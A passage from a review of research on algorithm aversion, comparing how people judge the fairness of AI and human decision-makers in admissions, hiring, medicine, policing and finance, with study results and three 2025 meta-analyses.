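Both gaps favor the algorithm, with Cohen's d values of about 1.75 and 0.49. The first gap is extremely large, but the statement behind it covers only one part of procedural fairness. A lottery would also be unbiased, and many applicants would still consider it an unfair way to award places. The second statement better reflects how fair the students considered the selection as a whole, and the algorithm's advantage on it was about a quarter as large.

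Marcinkowski and colleagues had predicted these results partly from the Dutch experiment, reasoning that admission is a high-impact decision for a student. They also called the application process a merely technical task. German universities fill most of the restricted places by school grades, so admission may have seemed both important and mechanical to the students. An experiment that doesn't vary the stakes can't show which of these mattered.

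The participants also had little to lose from a new system because they had already been admitted to a university. When asked to imagine that an AI had rejected them, they expressed only moderate willingness to protest (2.62 out of 5) or to avoid the university (2.75). The researchers did not ask the same questions about rejection by a committee, so these figures don't show whether rejection by an AI would provoke more anger.

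Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary on trust in serious decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transportation and financial investment. Some participants read about decisions with human involvement and others about decisions supported by automated AI systems. Participants considered the decisions with human involvement more trustworthy in every field except finance. The disadvantage of AI was smaller among participants who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

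Low stakes are unlikely to explain the exception for finance, because people can lose their savings in a bad investment. The exception fits better with the earlier evidence that people see financial decisions as relatively objective and are more open to algorithms for them. The experiment is also newer than the Dutch one, which makes it harder to argue that people have become comfortable with AI in serious decisions.

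### Comparing stakes within and across fields

The four studies that varied the stakes and compared algorithms with humans produced three different patterns:

| Study | How the stakes varied | What participants did | Algorithm's standing at higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues | Within media, health and justice | Rated fairness and risk | Better |
| Langer and colleagues | Within job interviews | Rated acceptance | Worse |
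| Filiz and colleagues | Across different fields | Chose an algorithm or an expert | Worse |
| Martin and Waldman | Across different fields | Rated legitimacy | About the same |

One possible explanation is that comparisons across fields mix stakes with other differences between the tasks. Medical diagnosis is more serious than recommending a recipe, but it also involves professionals with years of training, confidential information and patients whose bodies differ. Some serious decisions also involve moral choices, which people may not want a machine to make at all. A researcher who compares diagnosis with recipes could mistake the effect of any of these differences for an effect of stakes.

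Studies disagree about the effect of stakes even when each stays within one field. Higher stakes favored AI in the Dutch scenarios but counted against it in job interviews. Both studies also changed something besides the stakes. The Dutch scenarios apparently gave the algorithm more authority at high impact, and the interviews changed from training to selection. Staying within a field removes some of the differences between tasks, but researchers still have to write two versions in which only the consequences differ.

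Comparisons across fields don't agree either. Martin and Waldman found that the gap barely changed between unimportant and important company decisions, while Filiz and colleagues found more aversion in grave scenarios. Their fields overlap very little, and a rejected insurance claim is less likely to cause a death directly than a car crash. "High stakes" may therefore be too broad a category, and people may react differently to losing money, a job, their freedom or their life.

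### Fairness ratings and choices

The studies also differed in what participants had to do. People can rate fairness, which is a judgment about how someone ought to be treated, without expecting to live with the result, but choosing between an algorithm and an expert means taking responsibility for the consequences. Someone might consider an algorithm fairer because it treats everyone alike, but still choose a doctor to read their own scan because they would regret trusting an algorithm that turned out to be wrong.

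This could reconcile the Dutch ratings with the choices that Filiz and colleagues observed, but it doesn't fit the other results well. Langer and colleagues also used ratings, and they found a disadvantage for automation at high stakes. Orbán and Stefkovics found the same with ratings in most of the fields they studied, though they had no low-stakes comparison. The Dutch participants also rated decisions by AI as less risky than decisions by experts in high-impact scenarios. Perceived risk should affect choices more directly than perceived fairness does, so the participants' risk ratings would have predicted a preference for AI if they had been choosing for themselves.

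Only one of the four studies that varied the stakes measured choices. It also covered different fields from the others and, unlike them, gave participants accuracy figures for each option. These figures make its finding more troubling, because participants who believed them could not have chosen the expert for being more reliable at the task described. But some may have doubted the figures or assumed that a human's mistakes would be less severe. A 30% failure rate could mean many small errors or a few fatal ones, and people may care much more about that difference when choosing a driver than when choosing a recipe.

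Even the choices were partly hypothetical, because no real passenger, patient or defendant depended on them. An experiment with real consequences would be hard to run ethically at high stakes, but researchers could vary the payment for the same forecasting task. That would show whether people become more cautious about an algorithm when they have more to lose, though we would learn little about decisions over health or freedom.

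### Fear of human bias and fear of machine error

A third explanation is that higher stakes intensify whichever fear is already strongest. A more important decision would give people more reason to want an impartial algorithm if they worry mainly about favoritism or prejudice, and more reason to want a person if they worry mainly about a computer failing. This would predict appreciation of algorithms in courts and university admissions, and aversion to them in cars and hospitals.

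The German students' ratings fit the first half of the prediction. The students saw a much larger difference between AI and the committee in bias than in the fairness of the selection. Both concerns appear in the written answers that Helberger and colleagues collected from the same 958 people as the Dutch experiment. Among the 585 who clearly took a side, about 22 preferred AI because they thought nobody could manipulate it, while three cited manipulation in favor of humans. About 19 preferred humans because humans can compare arguments and consider the context, and about six preferred AI for that reason. One respondent wrote that an AI would fine a driver for running a red light, while a person could take a medical emergency into account.

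These numbers are small, and the question did not mention stakes. The Dutch experiment only partly fits the explanation. Fear of human bias would predict AI's advantage in justice, but participants also rated AI as fairer and less risky in high-impact health decisions, where a machine's error could injure someone. The Hungarian results count against the part about human bias, because participants trusted hiring decisions more when humans were involved, even though hiring is a familiar setting for human prejudice.

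People seemed to object to bias about equally whether it came from a human or an algorithm. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, basing a decision partly on race lowered its legitimacy by about 40 points when a human decided and 42 when an algorithm did. People may agree that bias is equally wrong from either source but disagree about which is more likely to be biased. If so, reports of discrimination by an algorithm could quickly remove its advantage in high-stakes decisions.

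Confidence in the people who currently make a decision may matter too, although distrust of them doesn't always make AI more attractive. For *Humans vs. AI*, Araujo, Brosius and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,643 people in ten European countries in July 2019. People who trusted the media more were more negative about AI creating or recommending news, which would make sense if they were satisfied with human journalists. But people who trusted institutions more in general were more positive about AI recommending news and moderating social media, perhaps because they expected those institutions to keep the technology under control.

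People who fear human bias may not want to remove it. The German students who considered human committees more biased were somewhat more inclined to avoid a university that used AI for admissions, even after accounting for how fair they considered the AI. The relationship was weak, and all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 4% of the differences in students' answers. Marcinkowski and colleagues speculate that some students hoped to influence a biased process in their favor.

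## Why the task changes the judgment, and whether a human check restores fairness

Most people would rather have a human than an algorithm evaluate an employee. The task seems to need human skill, is complex and partly subjective, and matters a great deal to the person evaluated, so we can't tell from the preference alone which of these features is responsible. Researchers have therefore also studied what people think an algorithm gets wrong. An employer who knows why people object has a better chance of addressing the objection.

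### Numbers without context

Newman, Fast and Harmon proposed in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020) that people see algorithms as reductionistic. In their account, people first assume that an algorithm turns their work into numbers and loses whatever is hard to count (quantification), and then conclude that it can't weigh the remaining facts in light of one another (decontextualization). People then see the decision as unfair because it is based on incomplete information, even if the algorithm treats everyone alike.

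In the first experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Either division managers or an algorithm had chosen the workers by considering "a variety of factors". On average, participants rated the managers' decisions 4.92 out of 7 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21, a Cohen's d of 0.50. They also rated what they thought had gone into the decision.

| What participants thought | Managers | Algorithm |
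|---|---|---|
| Weight of quantitative factors, such as hours worked (1–7) | 5.00 | 5.07 |
| Weight of qualitative factors, such as leadership skills (1–7) | 5.43 | 4.53 |
| Number of factors considered | 5.98 | 7.46 |

People objected to the algorithm because they expected it to neglect one kind of information, even though they thought it considered more factors overall than the managers did.

The ratings of qualitative factors statistically accounted for part of the fairness gap, but this kind of mediation analysis can't establish whether the belief or the dislike came first. Participants did not mark the algorithm down on quantitative factors, as they might have if they simply hated the idea of a computer choosing whom to fire. This makes a general dislike a less convincing explanation.

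Newman and colleagues varied the factors directly in a larger experiment. They described a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay to 1,654 employees of a private university, who knew that changes in personnel practices were coming. Either a human resources team or an algorithm would decide, and the process would emphasize either quantitative factors, such as project completion rates, or qualitative ones, such as potential for growth. The quantitative emphasis lowered perceived fairness by 0.28 points and the algorithm lowered it by 0.17, but the two did not interact, so the algorithm's disadvantage was about the same whichever factors the process emphasized.

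This result supports only part of the theory. People consider it less fair to judge employees by numbers, even when humans do the judging. But if people objected to algorithms because they expected algorithms to ignore leadership and attitude, the gap should have narrowed when the algorithm considered those qualities. Newman and colleagues suggest that people still expected the algorithm to take each quality out of context. The gap (d = 0.11) was also much smaller than in the first experiment, although the employees had more reason to take the question seriously. Only about 16% of the staff contacted took part, so they may not represent the rest.

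Newman and colleagues then gave the algorithm more context. In an experiment with 197 students, employees could record a video for their annual review to explain the challenges behind their sales figures. Either a manager or an algorithm evaluated the same figures and video. Students still rated the algorithm as less fair (3.87 versus 4.35), and they agreed more strongly that it would reduce them to a number and fail to put the facts together. More context apparently doesn't help much if people doubt that a computer can use it.

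### Patients who see themselves as exceptions

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied a related worry in medicine, that an AI provider is less able than a human one to account for a patient's unique characteristics and circumstances. They call this worry uniqueness neglect. A patient can believe that an algorithm works well for most people and still doubt that it will work for her.

People resisted medical AI when they imagined receiving the care themselves, but not when the care was for somebody else or when the AI's care was described as personalized. Resistance was also stronger among people who considered themselves more unique. A general distrust of medical computers would not produce this pattern, though people may also think less carefully about a stranger's treatment than about their own.

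The same finding limits what the explanation covers. Lee's participants objected strongly to algorithms that judged fictional workers, and Newman's first experiment concerned a company's unnamed employees. Worry about one's own uniqueness can't explain why people object on behalf of strangers, but the idea that algorithms lose context can.

A dispute about three of Longoni's experiments clarifies how strong the resistance is. Participants compared a human provider with a second provider, which was either another human or an AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Scores above 4 meant that they preferred the second provider. Longoni and colleagues had concluded that people resisted AI even when it performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that the averages showed the opposite preference:

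| Service | AI slightly better than the human | AI much better than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4 by more than chance would explain. The original analysis compared these averages with choices between two humans, so it showed only that people favored a superior human even more than a superior AI. When the human and the AI were equally accurate, participants preferred the human.

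Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance. The two sides now hardly disagree about behavior. Patients are averse to medical AI, but they will accept it if it is better by enough to outweigh that aversion.

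Two of the same researchers later offered another explanation. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 people and attributed the reluctance partly to algorithms seeming hard to understand. People also overestimated how well they understood how human doctors decide. A similar unfair comparison would help explain why Lee's participants judged managers more leniently than algorithms.

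### Decisions that seem to need a mind

Some objections are to the machine itself, regardless of the information it uses. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray drew on research into how people perceive minds, which distinguishes agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, from experience, the capacity to feel emotions and sensations such as pain. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people see humans as high in both, and machines as intermediate in agency and low in experience. Bigman and Gray argued that machines seem unqualified to make moral decisions because such decisions seem to require both capacities.

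In Bigman and Gray's first study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read about a new car in which either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make life-and-death decisions, and rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program (d = 1.60), which is among the largest gaps in this literature. They also found the same kind of aversion to machines making parole, medical and military decisions. It persisted even when participants read that the machine's decision had turned out well, so expecting bad outcomes can't fully explain it.

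The evidence that a machine's lack of a mind causes the aversion is less consistent. Perceptions of mind mediated the aversion, but as in Newman's experiment, it is unclear which came first. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of experience, the aversion did not fall. Making it seem more expert did reduce the aversion, but only when they emphasized its advantage over the human. Perhaps no short description can persuade people that a program feels anything. In a similar test by Castelo and colleagues, people who read that algorithms can understand emotions did rely on them more for a subjective stock forecast, though that is a much smaller concession than letting a machine decide who lives.

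Participants in the car study may also have wanted somebody to be answerable for a death, even if they thought the program reasoned perfectly well. A driver who makes a terrible choice can feel remorse, apologize and go to prison.

### The appeal of an impartial machine

Many people also see algorithms as more impartial than humans. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was +4.18. Yet 77% wanted the human to decide about them.

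Participants also thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One preferred a person because "The machine doesn't take into account my charm". Marcinkowski and colleagues suspected that some of their German students had a similar hope. People can believe that a machine is impartial and still hope to do better with a human.

Two further experiments made human bias more noticeable. In one, 369 people chose between a human and an AI for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. They read that the human had preferences for certain personal characteristics. In the other, 318 people imagined applying for a management job from a position that others in their industry either respected or looked down on.

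| Experiment | What participants knew | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about bias | 23% |
| Second | The human's bias favors them | 37% |
| Second | The human is biased, but they don't know in which direction | 63% |
| Second | The human's bias works against them | 81% |
| Third | Their industry respects them | 19% |
| Third | Their industry looks down on them | 41% |

Self-interest easily explains the 81%, especially since the researchers asked which procedure people would prefer if they wanted to secure the job, loan or place. But 63% still chose the AI when the direction of the bias was unknown and it could as easily have helped them as harmed them. So did more than a third of those whom the bias would have helped. Some people apparently want an impartial procedure even when a biased one would favor them.

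The preference for humans reversed only in the second experiment, where participants read that the human was biased. In the third, giving participants a reason to fear bias doubled the share who chose the AI, but 59% still chose the manager. The second experiment also compared the biased human with a program that ignored race, gender, age and social class, so we can't tell from it how people would react to a machine with a known bias.

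Policing gives people a more realistic reason to distrust the human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) on the enforcement of traffic laws. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police department. A camera works the same way whoever serves in the police, so the picture must have changed how participants saw the officers. Recording whether a car ran a red light is also a mechanical task that requires little context, so the result may not carry over to software that decides whom the police should stop and search.

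### Separating benefits from control

Schaap and colleagues doubt that people have much of a default aversion to algorithms. They argue that many experiments give participants little information about how well each decision-maker performs, so participants can assume that the human is better. From three experiments with 1,192 people, they concluded in 2023 that the benefits of a decision and the user's control over it matter more than whether the decision-maker is an algorithm.

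In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) varied these features separately for each option. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through a human expert or an algorithm. Each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final say to the participant or moved the money automatically. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

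| Change | Shift in preference toward that option |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's return rises from 3% to 21% | 2.40 points |
| Expert's return rises from 3% to 21% | 2.13 points |
| Participant gets the final say over the algorithm | 0.50 points |
| Participant gets the final say over the expert | 0.67 points |

The overall average was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral 4, so the researchers concluded that there was little evidence of aversion. But in half the groups, one option's promised return was seven times the other's. Participants in those groups gave extreme answers in both directions, which makes a small preference hard to detect.

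The groups with equal returns provide a better test. They averaged 3.38 when both options offered 3% and 3.64 when both offered 21%. If the groups were equally large, the combined preference for the expert is about half a point, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. A better return easily outweighed this modest aversion, much as better accuracy did for the patients in Longoni's experiments.

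The table can't show that benefits matter more than control in general, because the difference between returns of 3% and 21% is very large. Control might have seemed more important if the returns had been 9% and 10%.

### What each explanation predicts

Few of these experiments varied the kind of task, its complexity or the stakes, so the predictions in this table are mostly inferences from the theories.

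| Explanation | Type of task | Complexity | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | More aversion when important qualities are hard to count | More aversion when circumstances fall outside the rules | No clear prediction |
| Neglected uniqueness | More aversion when the decision is about oneself | More aversion when the circumstances are personal | No clear prediction |
| Missing mind | More aversion when the task seems to need feeling | More aversion when the difficulty is moral, but not when it is technical | More aversion when lives are at risk |
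| Impartiality | More appreciation where favoritism is easy | More appreciation when a rule can settle the case | More appreciation if people mainly fear human bias |
| Benefits and control | A preference for whoever people expect to do better | The same | A stronger preference for whoever does better |

The first three explanations all predict aversion to algorithms for evaluating an employee's performance, so we can't use Lee's and Nagtegaal's results on that task to distinguish between them. Nagtegaal's result for the expense allowance is more informative because people preferred the algorithm there. The impartiality explanation predicts this preference. The others explain only why people didn't mind the algorithm, unless people also expected it to do the job better.

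Impartiality does not explain the results of Lee's experiment. She predicted that it would make algorithms seem fairer for hiring and evaluation, and that prediction was wrong. People seem to count consistency in an algorithm's favor mainly when they think the rule covers everything that should influence the decision.

Some cases would separate the theories better. If a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients with identical records, the lost-context theory predicts little aversion to an algorithm, because there is no detail for it to miss. The missing-mind theory predicts strong aversion, because the choice is moral. The impartiality theory predicts that some people would welcome the algorithm. For a scan that shows unusual anatomy but raises no moral question, the lost-context theory predicts strong aversion and the missing-mind theory predicts little.

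Several explanations don't fully account for the effect of stakes. Algorithms' lack of a mind could explain the greater aversion that Filiz and colleagues found for driving and medical scans, but it doesn't explain the responses of the Dutch participants who rated AI as fairer than experts in serious health decisions. Benefits alone can't explain Filiz and colleagues' results either, because more serious consequences should have made the more accurate algorithm more attractive.

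### Adding a human check

Requiring a human to take part is a common remedy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note that European data protection law starts from the principle that nobody should be subject to a decision based on fully automated data processing, although it allows exceptions. The kind of check that would help depends on the objection. If people fear that an algorithm loses context, somebody has to look at the individual case. If they want a person to be answerable, giving a person final authority may be enough. If they distrust the official, a human check brings back the problem automation was supposed to solve.

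Newman and colleagues had 189 people read about how a company set annual bonuses, and varied how large a role humans played. In two versions an algorithm set the bonuses, either alone or with the human resources team allowed to adjust them by up to 10%. In the other two the team set the bonuses, either alone or with the option of consulting an algorithm. Participants considered the two processes led by the algorithm less fair than the two led by people (d = 0.47).

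The researchers concluded that letting a human adjust the result is not enough to overcome the perceived unfairness. Dietvorst and colleagues had earlier found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecast, even by as little as 2%. The two results are compatible, because adjusting a forecast yourself is different from learning that a personnel department may adjust your bonus. But the conclusion about bonuses rests on grouping the versions in pairs. The paper reports no direct comparison of the algorithm with and without human adjustment, and with about 47 people in each group, such a comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

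Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had about 400 Americans in each of four groups. All participants judged three procedures: predicting where violent crime will occur so that police can patrol there, admitting students to a school, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work. In the version with high human involvement, an official received the algorithm's prediction and always analyzed the case too. With low involvement, the official usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes analyzed the case separately, but kept the power to decide. In the fully automated version, nobody could override the algorithm. The table shows average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

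| Who decides | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human and algorithm, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human and algorithm, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People rated high human involvement as fairer than a human working alone, but it saves no work because the official still analyzes every case. Low involvement saves work, and its overall rating did not differ significantly from the human's, though it was clearly lower in school admission. The differences were small throughout, and even full automation scored above the midpoint of the scale.

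The policing results show why it matters which human does the checking. The algorithm-human gap was −0.01 there, compared with −0.45 for school admission. Participants did not rate the policing algorithm more highly than the others. They rated the police officer lower, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach connect with public awareness of police abuses such as the murder of George Floyd. Even so, the officer and the algorithm together scored about half a point higher than either alone. People may have hoped that each would correct the other's faults. (A school board also decided as a group, while the police and immigration officers acted alone, so distrust of the police may not be the only reason for the difference.)

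Participants also rated how accurate each procedure's predictions would be. They expected high involvement to be the most accurate, which partly explained why they rated it fairer. But they considered the algorithm alone about as accurate as the human alone (4.83 and 4.90), and expected accuracy explained none of the algorithm's disadvantage in fairness. This counts against the idea that people object to algorithms because they expect more mistakes. It fits better with a wish for a human to be responsible, or to be treated as more than a data point. It could also be consistent with Newman's explanation, because someone can accept that a computer accurately predicts a student's chance of graduating and still think the school should consider more than that chance.

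Other studies also support checks that leave the decision with a person. Bigman and Gray reduced the aversion by limiting machines to advice, and Longoni and colleagues eliminated it when AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. As Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarize it, Nagtegaal's study found no significant difference between the ratings of the hybrid and the human. In Waldman and Martin's policy vignettes, human governance helped most when decisions were highly important. All of these results concern what people think of a procedure, and an official who approves nearly everything could make it seem fairer without correcting any errors.

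### Explaining the result to the person affected

Giving reasons for an individual decision may also narrow the fairness gap, at lower cost than a human check. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 German adults official letters about a refugee's request to move, an application for a daycare place and an application to a master's program. Some letters had a human signature, while others were unsigned and stated that the decision was entirely automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. The table shows the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions for each version of the reasons, calculated from the paper's regression. Perceived fairness is the average of ratings of the outcome and the procedure on a seven-point scale.

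| Reason in the letter | Example from the daycare letter | Algorithm-human gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the refusal | −0.58 |
| Reference to the regulations | The decision follows the applicable regulations | −0.68 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, distance and admission date | −0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | Centers farther from home could have led to an offer | −0.21 |
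| Cause of the result | The chosen centers have no free place | −0.19 |

The two kinds of individual reason removed about two thirds of the gap in perceived fairness between signed and automated letters. They made both types of letter seem fairer, but helped automated ones more. An automated letter that gave the cause of the result scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with no reason, so an office that automated its decisions and began to explain them might well seem fairer than before.

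The remaining gap depended on the decision. With individual reasons, it was less than 0.1 points for university admission and about 0.2 points for the refugee's request, and neither gap was statistically significant. For daycare, it was still 0.26 to 0.36 points. Henning and Langenbach did not test why daycare was different.

Greater transparency about the rules is not enough to explain the improvement, because stating the general rule did not significantly narrow the gap. The students in Newman's study also objected to an algorithm after reading a detailed list of everything it would evaluate. A reason tied to the case at least shows that the decision responded to its facts, which should reassure people who fear that an algorithm loses context. It is harder to see how such a reason could answer the objection that an algorithm has no mind. The reason also does not have to reflect anything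 unique about the applicant. The mother who applied for daycare learned only that the centers she had chosen were full.

A full daycare center is also a reason almost anyone would accept. Performance evaluations are harder to justify because people disagree about what should count. If an employee reads in a letter that her rating is low because she missed sales targets, she has an individual reason, but it may also confirm her fear that the algorithm ignored the rest of her work.

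## What pooled studies show, and how study design changes the answer

A single experiment can compare only a few decisions, so its result may depend on which ones the researchers chose. A meta-analysis combines many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and lets researchers look for patterns across dozens of decisions. Three large meta-analyses of people's preferences between AI and humans appeared in 2025. All three report the algorithm-human gap as Cohen's d, with negative values meaning that people preferred the human.

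### Capability and the need for personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, proposed that people comparing AI with a human consider whether AI seems better at the task and whether the task seems to need personal treatment. Their capability-personalization framework predicts appreciation when AI seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary, and aversion otherwise.

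They tested this on 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports 93 different decision contexts. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personal treatment. The researchers then used these ratings to sort the contexts into four groups.

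The average gap was 0.27 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.37) where both conditions held, and −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37) in the other three groups together. The table gives an example and the average gap for each group. The table's averages come from a version of the analysis in the paper's supplement that leaves out eight extreme results.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
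|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | Predicting a product's sales: +0.27 | Diagnosing skin cancer: −0.43 |
| AI doesn't seem more capable | Running an experiment with human participants: −0.47 | Therapy: −0.36 |

MIT Sloan gives the first three examples. It also lists therapy among the tasks for which people want their own circumstances recognized, but placing therapy in the last group is an inference that assumes people also doubt that AI does it better.

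Aversion was slightly weaker for tasks like therapy, where both objections apply, than in the groups with only one objection, so the two did not simply add up. A need for personal treatment lowered the gap by 0.70 where AI seemed more capable and raised it by 0.11 where it didn't. People who already think AI is worse at a task may not need a second reason to prefer a human.

Results vary widely around these averages. In the group that showed appreciation on average, the standard deviation of the gaps was 0.31, so about a fifth of studies of such tasks would still find aversion if the gaps follow a normal distribution. The framework's most distinctive claim, that people resist even a capable AI when a task is personal, is based on the smallest group, of only 14 samples and 3,400 people. But the result stayed between −0.36 and −0.43 when the researchers changed how they divided the contexts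 or dropped the weaker studies.

Skin cancer is an awkward example of that claim. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) uses it to illustrate that patients often prefer human doctors even when AI is more accurate. But in experiments by Longoni and colleagues, which Pezzo and Beckstead later reexamined, people preferred the AI for skin cancer screening once they read that it performed better. This meta-analysis includes the paper that reported those experiments. Telling a patient that a specific AI outperforms a specific doctor is different from coders' general impression that AI is good at diagnosis, and it can outweigh the patient's wish for personal treatment.

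### Where the framework overlaps with older explanations

Qin and colleagues also tested logical reasoning and emotion, two features close to those that Castelo and colleagues had studied. Thirteen coders rated from 1 to 6 how much each context involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotions. No combination of these ratings, with each other or with the original two ratings, identified a group of tasks with significant appreciation.

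The results for emotion are more informative. Where AI seemed more capable, the gap was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, and neither differed significantly from zero. Where it didn't, the gaps were −0.53 and −0.50. Emotion therefore made little difference, whether or not AI seemed more capable. This fits the idea that people resist algorithms on emotional tasks mainly because they expect the algorithms to do badly.

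The test of logical reasoning was weaker because nearly 90% of the results came from contexts that the coders considered highly analytical, which left few other tasks to compare them with.

The framework's success is also less surprising because asking whether AI is more capable than a human at a task is close to asking which of them people would prefer. Lee's pilot had the same problem. The framework's coders were not the original participants, which avoids some of the circularity. But the experiments date from 2000 to 2022, so a coder rating AI's ability to drive a car or write a news story may have a different machine in mind from the one participants imagined in 2005.

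A single rating per context also can't reflect how people in different roles see the same task. MIT Sloan observes that a recruiter may see ranking resumes as impersonal, while an applicant considers it very personal. The framework could then predict appreciation among recruiters and aversion among applicants for the same software.

The meta-analysis also doesn't independently confirm the classic experiments, because its pool includes the Lee, Castelo, Nagtegaal and Newman studies, along with both the original "aversion" and "appreciation" papers. It shows that many of these results can be grouped by two features, but new experiments would be needed to show that changing either feature changes people's preferences.

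### Domains, labels and the human alternative

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average gap of −0.21. The researchers' own statistical output, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks this down by type of task and study:

| Domain | Number of results | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
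| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 |
| Health care | 55 | −0.19 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Law and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Transportation | 7 | −0.80 |

Only social welfare and law differed significantly from operations and management. The figure for transportation is the most extreme, but it comes from seven results.

Neither stakes nor subjectivity alone explains the order. Health care and entertainment have almost the same gap, even though decisions about illness usually have higher stakes than choosing a movie. The domains are also broad. "Operations and management" could include both scheduling shifts and evaluating workers, two tasks that had very different gaps in Lee's experiment.

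Zehnle and colleagues tested two of the features directly. The gap was −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference of −0.07 (p = 0.37). It was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest, a difference of −0.11 (p = 0.11). Neither difference is significant, but the 95% intervals run from about −0.23 to +0.09 for subjectivity and from −0.25 to +0.03 for consequences. The data are therefore compatible with each feature having no effect on the gap or an effect as large as the average aversion. Larger effects in particular settings are also possible, because averages across studies mix different people, questions and tasks.

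The human's expertise mattered more than either feature. The gap was −0.27 when studies compared AI with an expert and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. This helps explain why Dietvorst and Logg, who did not use professionals as the human alternative, found no general preference for humans. Comparing a simple task done by a clerk with a complex one done by a doctor would change both the task and the human's expertise.

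The gap was also larger when AI had extensive autonomy (−0.28) than when its autonomy was limited (−0.05). It was similar for machines called "algorithms", "assistants" or "systems" (−0.17 to −0.24), but much larger for robots (−0.83).

That last result conflicts with Qin and colleagues, who found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. Robots account for only 13 of Zehnle's 440 results, and the robots in the two sets of studies may have done different jobs. People may react differently to a restaurant robot that carries plates than to one that makes decisions about people.

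### Moral decisions and wider consequences

Comparing one feature at a time can mislead if, for example, most legal studies also give the machine more authority. Li, Lai and Wang (2025) tried to reduce this problem in *From Tools to Agents* by estimating the effects of 22 features together. Across their 287 results from 136 studies, with more than 119,000 participants, the average gap was −0.15 (95% interval −0.22 to −0.08).

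With the other features held constant, the gap was 0.20 lower for tasks that involved a moral judgment and 0.23 lower for tasks that used sensitive personal data. It was 0.34 lower when AI carried out the decision itself instead of giving advice. Telling people that AI was more capable than humans, or choosing a task where it seemed so, raised the gap by 0.48. (The last estimate comes from only 21 results.)

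Of these features, moral relevance is the closest to complexity. Li and colleagues argue that moral decisions are inherently complex because calculating costs and benefits may not settle what is right. But they counted court decisions and hiring as moral, and these also have serious consequences for the people affected. None of the three meta-analyses coded complexity in Nagtegaal's sense, so there is no pooled estimate of its effect.

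Li and colleagues also found no significant effect of societal externality (−0.06, p = 0.59), which they coded as whether a decision affected anyone besides the user. This is different from stakes, because a patient's cancer diagnosis could count as affecting only the user. In a meta-analysis of customer service, *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer (2026) divides risk into functional, psychological and social types. These distinctions matter because a faulty product, an upsetting conversation and public embarrassment give people different reasons to want a human.

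Studies of employment are numerous but offer limited evidence about task features. In a meta-analysis on perceived fairness, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023) combined 21 business studies with 7,818 participants. People considered algorithmic decisions less fair and more threatening than human ones, and found organizations that used them less attractive. The results varied between groups of cultures, but not with participants' average age or the share of women. The researchers discussed other contextual factors only qualitatively. In their larger 2026 analysis, Moritz and colleagues also found that algorithmic decisions reduced people's intention to pursue a job, so employers that use them could lose applicants.

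### How the experiment changes the gap

The three general meta-analyses disagree about the effects of several features of study design. In the table, "worse" and "better" describe how each feature changed AI's standing relative to humans.

| Study feature | Qin and colleagues | Zehnle and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
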